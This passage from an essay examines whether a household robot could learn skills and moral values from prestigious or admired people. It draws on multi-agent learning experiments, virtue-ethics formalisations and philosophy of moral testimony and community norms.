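where π_own is the learner's own policy, π_expert always takes the step that brings the learner closest to the expert, and ω is the weight on following. Suppose the learner would go left 20% of the time by itself, the expert is to the left and ω is 0.5. The learner then goes left 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1, or 60%, of the time. Value shaping changes what the learner expects instead. Whenever the expert takes an action in some place, the learner adds a bonus to its own estimate of that action's value there. If going left at a certain corner was worth 10 and the bonus is 5, it is now worth 15.

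After the expert left, learners that used value shaping kept performing at about the expert's level because the bonuses remained. Among learners that had only stayed close to the expert, performance dropped sharply for those without an internal map of the grid, and they did worse than agents that had never had an expert. Those with a map could rehearse routes in simulation, and eventually did better than all the others.

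Following the expert also improved the learners' maps, which ended up more like the expert's than those of agents that had learned alone, especially near the rewards. This happened because the learners spent more time in the places where the expert went, although they never tried to infer what it knew. When the researchers swapped two of the rewards, the old bonuses could lead learners the wrong way and performance dropped, but the learners with maps recovered.

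These results suggest that a robot may not need to model the grandmother's thoughts to learn from her. Keßler and colleagues did not test a learner that infers the expert's thoughts, so they cannot say which approach is better. Their learner also could not choose its teacher, unlike the robot arm that measured its progress with three teachers. Value shaping adds the same bonus whoever is acting, so a popular but incompetent teacher would make bad actions look good, and the learner would have to discover the mistake through its own rewards.

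### Language models that copy their neighbours

Language models can take part in similar experiments without special training, because researchers can describe the game in words. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) had groups of 16 agents search a grid for high payoffs over 15 rounds. Each agent was a separate copy of the model gpt-oss-120b and could see the past choices and payoffs of three neighbours. The researchers compared the agents' results with those of people who played a similar game in an experiment published in 2012, and with those of two search programs that used Bayesian statistics to balance promising places against unexplored ones.

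The researchers counted a choice as copying if it was within a distance of 3 from any neighbour's previous choice, on a grid 101 squares wide. They also correlated how often each player copied with how much it earned. The last column shows how often a group found a payoff of at least 99 out of 100, with the range across three difficulty levels.

| Players | Copying rate | Correlation between copying and payoff | Groups that nearly found the peak |
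|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, default | 77% | 0.25 | 25–54% |
| Language model, told to start at random | 86% | 0.42 | 62–76% |
| Bayesian programs | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 | 91–99% |
| People | 54% | 0.69 | Not comparable |

The Bayesian programs copied about as often as the default model and did much better, so copying a lot was not in itself a mistake. But their copying was closely associated with high payoffs, while the default model's was not. He and colleagues interpret this to mean that the default model imitated its neighbours' locations rather than their success.

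The figures don't quite establish that. The correlation compares players who copied more with players who copied less, and doesn't show whether players copied the neighbour with the highest payoff. The measure can also count coincidence as copying. In 7,677 of 7,680 cases, a default agent's first choice was the centre of the grid, (50, 50). If it moved to (52, 51), it would still be close enough to its neighbours' first choices to count as copying them. Starting at the same point also meant the agents missed the chance to explore 16 places at once, and one sentence telling them to start at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points. The study used one model and one form of prompt, and the people had searched different grids.

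### Attention at the top of the list

In that experiment, each agent saw the same three neighbours throughout. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) let agents decide whether to observe anyone, and whom. In their first game, ten agents repeatedly chose among 25 options with unknown average payoffs. Before choosing, an agent could look at one peer's latest choice and payoff, but its deliberation and actions used the same limited allowance of text.

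A simple program without a language model earned about 0.26 more per round when it could observe peers, so the game did reward social learning. None of the three language models gained a clear advantage, though not because they copied bad choices. The options GPT-OSS-20B copied were better than anything the copier had found by itself in 93% of the cases where the two could be compared. But the group as a whole tried fewer options, so there was less for anyone to discover. Qwen3-14B often used up its allowance before choosing anything, and completed a choice in 81% of rounds when it could observe peers, compared with 98% alone. Fixing either problem did not give the social groups a reliable advantage.

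In a second experiment, groups of five agents wrote and revised "skill files" (instructions for doing a task) and could copy one another's. Over 49 rounds, GPT-OSS-120B observed peers 36% of the time and GLM-5.3-Flash 8% of the time. When they did, both models often chose the peers who came first in the list of names. The first peer scored on average 0.11 percentage points lower than the others for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.47 points lower for GLM-5.3-Flash, but neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

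Jha and colleagues always listed the peers in the same order, so they can't tell whether the models preferred particular peers or whichever were at the top of the list. If the models preferred the top of the list, a robot that counted who observed whom would judge an agent prestigious only because of its position. Nakata and colleagues' simulated agents also gained followings without being better than the others, but through early luck.

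The researchers also tried choosing peers by their record. For each peer, a program calculated

(*S* + 0.5) / (*N* + 1) + √(2 ln *T* / (*N* + 1))

where *N* is the number of times it had observed that peer, *S* is the sum of the scores it saw, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *T* is the total number of observations plus the number of agents. The left-hand part estimates how good the peer is, and the right-hand part is a bonus for peers it has seldom observed. Suppose *T* is 25. A peer with an average score of 0.7 over eight observations gets 0.68 + 0.85 = 1.53, while one with a score of 0.5 from a single observation gets 0.50 + 1.79 = 2.29. The program would observe the second peer. A robot with such a bonus would eventually consult the shy lodger whom nobody admires.

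This program showed no clear advantage over choosing peers at random. One likely reason is that copying had already spread the same few skills, so the peers' scores were almost identical. When GPT-OSS-120B itself decided whom to copy, the five skills in use at the end of a run came from an average of one first revision, compared with nearly five when the agents worked alone. When five agents agree because their skills have the same origin, their agreement provides about as much evidence as one agent's judgment.

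Neither model clearly outperformed agents working alone with the same amount of computation. The researchers chose small or inexpensive models so they could run many groups, and more capable models might choose their teachers better.

### Whether any learner used deference

None of these five studies let a learner use other agents' deference to a teacher as evidence that the teacher was good. The learners saw rewards, actions or the popularity of solutions. A side experiment by Jha and colleagues came closest. In one condition, agents saw how widely the group used each of eight ready-made procedures and how well each had performed. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of popularity from that of success, and using a procedure isn't the same as respecting a person. Language models give weight to a source that a prompt calls verified, but these experiments don't show that they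 can work out whom to trust from their peers' behaviour.

A small change to Goal Cycle would test this. Instead of adding an agent's own reward to *c*, researchers could add the number of other agents that followed it to its last tile. They could then train novices with a colour based on rewards, a colour based on followers, both or neither. If the follower colour helped when rewards were hidden, the novices would have learned to use something like prestige. If it still helped when rewards were visible, prestige would carry information that success did not, as the third premise requires.

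The groups would need more than three agents, and some of the followers would need experience of the experts, or their choice of whom to follow would carry no information. Researchers could also add an agent that fines others for walking away from it. A crowd would soon follow this agent and it would turn deep blue, so a novice that had learned only to follow blue agents would join the crowd.

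## Whether prestige is a reason to adopt someone's values

Suppose the robot learned to fillet from the grandmother because the neighbours respect her, and the family now finds fewer bones in its fish. On Thursday evening the robot has to decide whether to order fish for Friday, and the daughter asks it not to. If the fourth premise is true, the grandmother's competence gives the robot a reason to share her view that the Friday meal matters more than the fish.

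### Learning values through admiration

People pick up preferences from those they admire. The children in Chudek and colleagues' experiments copied what the watched adult ate and drank, and Byrnes thinks a fan may take up a hobby because she imagines that the star she admires would approve. These examples describe how people come to value things, but supporting the premise also requires a reason to think those things are worth valuing.

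An example from the philosopher Sarah McGrath comes closer to providing a reason to adopt someone's values. Ted thinks same-sex relationships are wrong, then discovers that his co-worker Fred, whom he considers a good person, is in one. McGrath thinks Ted can reasonably treat this as evidence that such relationships are not wrong. If good people seldom do wrong, then a good person doing something is some evidence that it is acceptable. But Ted's reasoning relies on his belief that Fred is a good person, and it would not work if he knew only that Fred was good at his job.

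Virtue ethics gives exemplary people an even larger role. Virtue ethicists hold that the best action is the one a virtuous person would perform, whereas utilitarians judge an action by its consequences and deontologists judge it by principles. In *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018) point out that Confucian, Aristotelian and Buddhist ethics all direct learners to exemplary people. They also cite Julia Annas, who compares becoming virtuous to learning tennis or the piano. A beginner follows instructions without much thought, and later acts on an understanding gained from experience and reflection. If kindness is like a skill, a robot might learn it from a kind person much as it learns filleting from a cook. But the robot would need a teacher who is good at being kind, and that might not be the best cook on the street.

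### A formal definition of an exemplar

Govindarajulu and colleagues translated the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's version of virtue ethics into formal logic. In her view, people learn moral words by pointing. They can use the word "water" correctly without knowing any chemistry, as long as they know what it refers to. Similarly, they can learn what honesty is by studying honest people, whom they find through the admiration they feel.

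To define admiration, the researchers first give every event a value:

ν(*e*, *t*) = Σ [utility at *y* of the states *e* starts − utility at *y* of the states *e* ends]

The sum runs over every moment *y* after *t*, up to a chosen horizon. Suppose the grandmother gives the lodger the last bowl of soup. This starts a state in which he is well fed, worth 3 at each of the next four moments, and ends a state in which there is soup in the fridge, worth 1 at each of those moments. The value of her action is 4 × (3 − 1), or 8.

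The other definitions build on this one:

1. A learner admires another agent's action if it was pleased when the action happened and believes that the action's value is positive.
2. The other agent becomes an exemplar for the learner after triggering admiration *n* times.
3. An agent has a trait if it has acted in the same way in at least *m* situations. The trait links that kind of action to a general description of those situations.
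4. If the learner believes that an exemplar has a trait, it adopts the trait.
5. A virtuous agent is an exemplar for at least *n* agents, and a virtue is a trait that at least *n* virtuous agents have.

The definition of a virtuous agent is close to a prestige score, because it is based on the number of admirers. It is stricter than a count of followers, since each admirer must believe that the agent did something good, but that belief doesn't have to be true.

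People often learn a virtue from a few examples, so the researchers chose a learner that doesn't need much data. It finds the pattern that several examples share. If an exemplar is honest when talking with Alice, Bob and Charlie, the learner infers that it should be honest when talking with anyone. But it can generalize too broadly. A robot that saw the grandmother serve fish to the father, the aunt and the lodger might infer that it should serve fish to everyone, including the daughter.

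Govindarajulu and colleagues tested the system on a seller who has one new item and one old item and describes both accurately. They gave a theorem-proving program these facts, the definitions and the statement that the observer considered the seller an exemplar. In 3.6 seconds, the program derived a trait for the observer, who described another item accurately when asked. The test shows that the program can apply a trait once an exemplar is specified, but not that it can find an exemplar, because the researchers supplied one.

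The trait is also narrower than ordinary honesty. It requires the observer to report something it believes is true if reporting it has positive value. When the truth would lose a sale, the trait might not require the observer to tell it. That depends on the utilities, and the researchers leave open where those should come from.

### Inferring what an exemplar wants

A robot could instead try to infer the goals behind an exemplar's behaviour. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, propose using inverse reinforcement learning for this. A reward function is a rule for how good each outcome is. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a high reward, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function that would best explain someone's behaviour. The robot can then use that function to choose its own actions, even in situations where it never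 saw the exemplar.

Suppose the robot considers two explanations of the Friday dinners equally likely: the grandmother values eating fish, or she values having the family together. Ordinary Fridays don't help it decide, because she would cook fish for everyone in either case. Then one week the fishmonger is closed. The robot assumes she would still hold the dinner 90% of the time if she cared about company and 20% of the time if she cared about fish. She makes a bean stew for everyone. The odds that she cares about company rise to 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82%. If she does care about company, a bean stew every Friday might satisfy both her and her granddaughter. The robot would have missed this solution if it had only copied what she did.

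Berberich and Diepold did not test their proposal, and they describe serious problems with the data. Accounts of historical exemplars, such as Plutarch's biographies and religious texts, are probably too few and describe situations unlike ours. The researchers therefore suggest recording many people as they act in a set of realistic situations. These people would not always act well, but Berberich and Diepold expect them to act better than usual because they would know they were being recorded.

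They also argue that a machine that had learned temperance would not want to improve itself without limit or remove its own temperance. Even if this is true, the machine would first have to learn temperance correctly, and inverse reinforcement learning can only recover the exemplar's goals, whether those goals are good or bad.

### Competent people with bad ends

Competence is the ability to achieve one's ends, and a person can be very good at achieving bad ends. If the robot became an apprentice to a notorious burglar, his prestige among other burglars might correctly indicate that he was good at opening locks, and his record would confirm it. But neither his prestige nor his record is evidence that he is right to ignore other people's claims to their property.

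A defender of the premise can reply that people also respect good character, as the Andaman Islanders did. The robot could add the label "conduct" to its graph of who defers to whom, and learn its values only from people whom many others defer to on conduct. This would rule out most burglars. But the robot would then rely on evidence of good character, so the defender would have to give up the claim that competence is a reason to adopt someone's values. There is also little evidence about how accurately reputation reflects good character. The researchers who studied the Hadza could test a hunter's aim, but none of the field studies described earlier included a similar test of kindness.

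Another reply is that a person's values may have helped her succeed. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, suggest that an agent that can't plan far ahead may benefit from valuing the goals that earlier learners acquired. A child who comes to care about clean hands avoids some infections without understanding how infections spread. Similarly, the robot might reasonably learn patience from the craftsman, since patience probably makes his chairs better. But this argument only supports adopting values that contribute to success. The grandmother, for example, would fillet fish just as well if she thought eating them was wrong and did it only for the money.

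### Values that spread with useful skills

A value that doesn't contribute to success can still spread if it happens to accompany a skill that does. Mesoudi simulates this in *Model 4*, from the same series of tutorials as the model of Rogers' paradox. Each of 10,000 agents has two traits. The first determines its payoff, which is 1.1 for agents with version A and 1 for agents with version B. The second has versions X and Y and does not affect payoffs.

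Each member of a new generation picks one member of the previous generation and copies both traits. The probability of picking a particular agent is its payoff divided by the sum of everyone's payoffs. If *p* is the share of agents with A, the share in the next generation is on average

*p*′ = 1.1*p* / (1 + 0.1*p*)

At the start only 1% of agents have A. The simulation links the traits for 90% of agents, giving X to those with A and Y to those with B. The other 10% get X or Y at random. As a result, 95% of agents with A have X, compared with 5% of agents with B. Apart from chance, copying preserves these percentages, because agents take both traits from the same person. The share of agents with X is therefore about 0.05 + 0.9*p*, which gives the following figures:

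| Rounds of copying | Agents with A (useful) | Agents with X (no effect) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 6% |
| 25 | 10% | 14% |
| 50 | 54% | 54% |
| 75 | 93% | 89% |
| 149 | Over 99% | 95% |

X goes from rare to nearly universal without benefiting anyone. In Mesoudi's runs without the initial link, X drifted at random, and when A had no advantage, neither trait increased. So the spread of X depends on both the link and people copying those who are successful. Mesoudi compares this to fans who copy a footballer's tattoos. In the fishing village, A could be a better way of casting a net and X the belief that fish don't matter.

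Mesoudi asks readers, as an exercise, to find out whether a harmful trait can spread this way too. Suppose X lowers an agent's payoff by 0.05. By the same method, and again ignoring chance, X would reach about 19% of the population after some 80 rounds and then decline, because agents with A and Y do better than agents with A and X. Copying successful people would eventually remove the harmful trait. But the payoff includes only effects on the agent itself. A value that harms fish, strangers or future generations but doesn't lower its holder's payoff is neutral in the model, and it can spread to nearly everyone.

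Mesoudi defends copying in bundles on the grounds that it may be easier than finding out which traits matter. This works for the girl who copies the hunter's charcoal and prayers, since they do her little harm. It is a weaker defence of copying values, because a bad value may harm people other than the copier.

The robot may also be able to separate a person's skill from their moral views. If it finds two excellent cooks who disagree about whether eating fish is wrong, it will know that neither view is necessary for cooking well. It can then learn technique from both and look elsewhere for guidance on eating fish. If the only excellent cook it knows is the grandmother, it can't make this comparison.

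People can also copy a successful person's standard of success. Mesoudi describes earlier work by Boyd and Richerson in which learners copy a footballer's taste for tattoos as well as the tattoos. Under certain conditions, both the tattoos and the taste for them become more extreme. A robot that learned from the grandmother whom to admire could end up choosing all its later teachers by her standard.

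### Choosing whom to admire

A learner needs some values before it can decide whom to admire. Under Govindarajulu and colleagues' definitions, whoever sets the robot's utilities takes a side in the family's argument, because those utilities determine whether the robot can admire the grandmother for cooking a fish. Suppose that feeding the family is worth 5. If the life of a fish is worth 2, cooking one has a value of 3 and the robot can admire her for it, but if the life of a fish is worth 8, the value is −3 and the robot can never admire her for it.

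Relying on prestige does not avoid this problem. The robot could use its neighbours' admiration without having utilities of its own, but it would need a reason to trust the neighbours' values, because those determine whom they admire. McGrath (2023) argues more generally that judging how reliable other people are about moral questions usually requires moral judgement of one's own. The philosopher Cholbi likewise argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on which moral theory is correct.

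Hills (2013) offers a partial answer in *Moral Testimony*. A learner only needs somebody with the experience and judgement to be right about the question at hand, not every moral question, and such a person may not be so hard to find. Hills also discusses Karen Jones's case of Peter, who is committed to avoiding sexism and racism but is bad at noticing them. He recognises blatant cases himself, and sometimes subtler ones after others explain them. When women he knows call a man sexist and he can't see why, Jones thinks he should believe them.

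Peter's method is like that of a robot that trusts the grandmother about an unfamiliar fish because she was right about twenty common ones. The robot could keep a similar record for moral judgement. If the aunt says that the lodger feels hurt when the robot serves him last, the robot can ask him. If she proves right in several such cases, the robot would have some reason to trust her when she notices something it can't confirm. This record would be better evidence of her judgement than her prestige, and the robot could build it even if nobody admired her.

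Such a record works only where people share enough values to agree on the answers. Everyone in the family thinks it is wrong to kick the cat or lie to the lodger about his rent. The grandmother and the daughter would both get a perfect score on those questions, so the robot could not use their scores to decide which of them to believe about the fish.

### Taking someone's word on a moral question

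Even if the robot found somebody with excellent moral judgement, it is unclear whether it should simply accept what she said. Hills begins with the question of whether it is acceptable to eat meat. Most people would take a friend's word that animals can suffer, but many would find it odd to take her word that eating them is wrong without hearing any reasons. Hills calls a moral claim given without reasons "pure moral testimony".

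*Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), also by McGrath, turns this oddness into a puzzle. Moral realists think there are moral facts. If they are right, some people should know more of these facts than others, and deferring to those people should be as ordinary as deferring to a doctor. McGrath does not conclude that people can't get moral knowledge from others. According to Phillips's (2020) review of her later book, *Moral Knowledge*, her working hypothesis is that people can acquire moral knowledge in any of the ways they acquire ordinary empirical knowledge.

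Philosophers have proposed several explanations for why moral deference seems odd. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that people find it odd for the same reason they find it odd to defer to somebody who is no better placed than they are to know the answer. Hills thinks moral understanding is the important thing. A person who understands why something is wrong can explain the reasons in her own words and use them to judge similar cases. She develops these abilities by practice, and testimony alone usually can't provide them.

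Hills also argues that an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, but his action lacks moral worth. Julia Markovits disagrees. She thinks someone who acts on moral advice can have a good reason for doing so, just as a patient has a good reason to take a medicine on a doctor's advice. Robert Howell is concerned with character. He thinks a person who accepts that she should help the needy, but feels no inclination to, lacks the unity of thought and feeling that virtue requires. Paulina Sliwa thinks there is nothing wrong with moral deference itself. In some of the standard examples, the disturbing part seems to be that the person doesn't know that killing innocent people is wrong.

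A kitchen robot needs to be able to deal with new cases, even if the moral worth of its actions doesn't matter. If the daughter only says that buying fish is wrong, the robot won't know what to do about prawns, mussels or milk. If she explains that fish can feel pain, it can look for evidence about prawns and mussels, and ask how dairy farmers treat their cows. It can also check whether fish do feel pain. Her reasons are therefore more useful to the robot than her verdict, and it can evaluate them without knowing what anyone thinks of her.

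Hills accepts that some people, including children and those with badly flawed judgement, should do as they are told on moral matters. An early household robot might be in the same position. That would justify deferring to someone with good moral judgement, but prestige for cooking doesn't indicate such judgement. Dowding makes a distinction that would suit the robot. He accepts that society should take advice from bodies such as ethics committees, but denies that their authority comes from members knowing better than others what is moral.

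### Whose values count

Different groups honour different people. One might respect someone in a suit, and another someone with a mohawk, so the values the robot learned would depend on whose deference it could see. Choosing by prestige would also give more influence to people who already have a lot. If the robot weighted people's values by their PageRank scores in the earlier four-person example, Ben's would count almost ten times as much as Ana's, although she has as much at stake as he does.

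*AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (Miller, 2022) describes a domestic robot that serves a mother, a father, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. Their interests conflict, so the robot can't always please everyone. Hardly anybody defers to the toddler or the grandparent, yet they depend on the robot more than anyone else in the house. The robot might be right not to learn to cook from either of them, but it would be wrong to conclude that their comfort doesn't matter. Prestige can at most help the robot decide whom to learn from, and it has no bearing on whose interests should count.

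Defenders of prestige can reply that every method of choosing gives somebody more influence. If everyone in the household had an equal vote, the daughter would always lose. People at least defer to prestigious people freely, so prestige might resemble a vote they have chosen to give someone they trust. A commenter on Miller's essay similarly suggests that some people may have thought more about ethics and deserve more trust as representatives of everyone's values.

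The comparison with voting fails because the neighbours have asked the grandmother only about fish. They have not authorised her to speak for them on animal welfare, and might object if they learned that the robot had assumed they had. The robot can ask them whether they trust her to speak for them.

Two of the proposals for learning from exemplars replace spontaneous deference with a formal choice. Berberich and Diepold suggest that each "cultural zone" could select its exemplars democratically. Seeamber and Badea's *If our aim is to build morality into an artificial agent* (2023) proposes three stages. A "deciding group" would first select people of virtuous character, fixed rules would then filter their recorded actions, and a review board would consider the foreseeable consequences. The filters would help because even an admirable person sometimes acts badly. But someone must still appoint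 the deciding group, and a zone's majority could choose exemplars whom its minorities have good reason to fear.

Miller cites evidence that most people in most cultures consider murder worse than assault, assault worse than theft, and theft worse than voluntary trade. A robot could learn these judgements from almost anyone, so it would not need prestige to choose a teacher. It would need help choosing mainly on questions where people disagree, because its answer would then depend on whom it learned from.

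### Learning from approval

A robot could also acquire values by learning what the people around it approve of, without choosing anyone to admire. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built a simulated learner that does this. It moves around a five-by-five grid with obstacles and a green square. It receives a penalty of 0.045 for each step forward, and its only reward for reaching the green square is 0.4 from a caregiver.

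An ordinary reinforcement learner learned to reach the square while the caregiver was present. The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, and the learner soon stopped going there. This is what the rewards would lead one to expect, because every step still had a cost and nothing paid for it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner therefore gave another learner a second network, which predicted the caregiver's reward for each action. Its total reward was

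*U* = *R*ₑ + *P R*ₛ + (1 − *P*) *R*ᵢ

where *R*ₑ is the reward or cost from the environment, *R*ₛ is the caregiver's reward and *R*ᵢ is the network's prediction of it. *P* is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when the caregiver is absent. After the caregiver left, this learner rewarded itself and went on reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

Learners that had trained with one obstacle also practised on grids with five, using only the rewards they predicted. They did better than learners that had stopped training, and about as well as learners whose caregiver was still rewarding them. In another task, the learner had to move a boulder so that a second agent could reach its goal, and the caregiver rewarded the learner when the agent got there. The learner kept helping after the caregiver had gone.

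The method failed when the network was trained on only a twelfth of the usual data. The learner earned more and more of its own predicted reward but reached the green square less often, and sometimes went round in loops. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also warn that a learner can mistake a means for an end. If the caregiver had praised the learner for moving the boulder, it might have learned to value moving boulders.

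This learner had only one caregiver, so it never had to deal with conflicting approval. Suppose the father gives the robot 0.4 for serving fish and the daughter gives it −0.4. If each reacts to half the meals, a network that minimises its squared error will predict 0, and the robot will be indifferent to serving fish, which neither of them wants. If the father reacts to three meals out of four, the prediction becomes 0.2, and the robot will favour fish because he is home more often. If the network's input also includes who is present, the robot may learn to serve fish only when the daughter is out. Learning from approval does not require prestige, but it gives the most influence to those who react most often or most strongly, such as the feared boss.

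### Learning what a community accepts

The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield rejects the idea that a machine should start from individual preferences. In *Alignment is social*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, she argues that human societies bring people into line through shared judgements about which behaviour is acceptable, rather than by giving them the same preferences. Societies develop these judgements through informal and formal processes that she calls institutions, and people adjust their behaviour to fit. She proposes building "normatively competent" agents. She also suggests training models to justify their behaviour in ways that hold up in debate, and using juries to oversee what models do.

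In the kitchen, the robot would look for rules that the family already treats as settled, so it would not have to decide whether the grandmother or the daughter is right about fish. For example, after many arguments, the family may have agreed to serve fish on Fridays, give the daughter something else, and not make fun of her for it. The daughter can accept this arrangement and still believe the meal is wrong. If there is no such rule, the robot can ask the family to make one.

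Hadfield's proposal better suits a robot that serves several people, because it leaves them free to disagree. But a community's rules can be unjust, as laws that permitted slavery were, and a robot that learned only what people accepted would have accepted those laws too. The robot also belongs to several communities at once. The family may allow something that the town forbids, so the proposal needs a way to decide which judgement applies.

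Prestige could still be useful to such a robot as evidence of how a community reaches its judgements. If everyone stops arguing about the Friday menu once the grandmother has spoken, the robot has learned something about how the family settles disputes. It can follow her ruling because the family accepts it, without adopting her view of fish. But it would need to know whether the others accept her ruling or are only afraid to challenge it.
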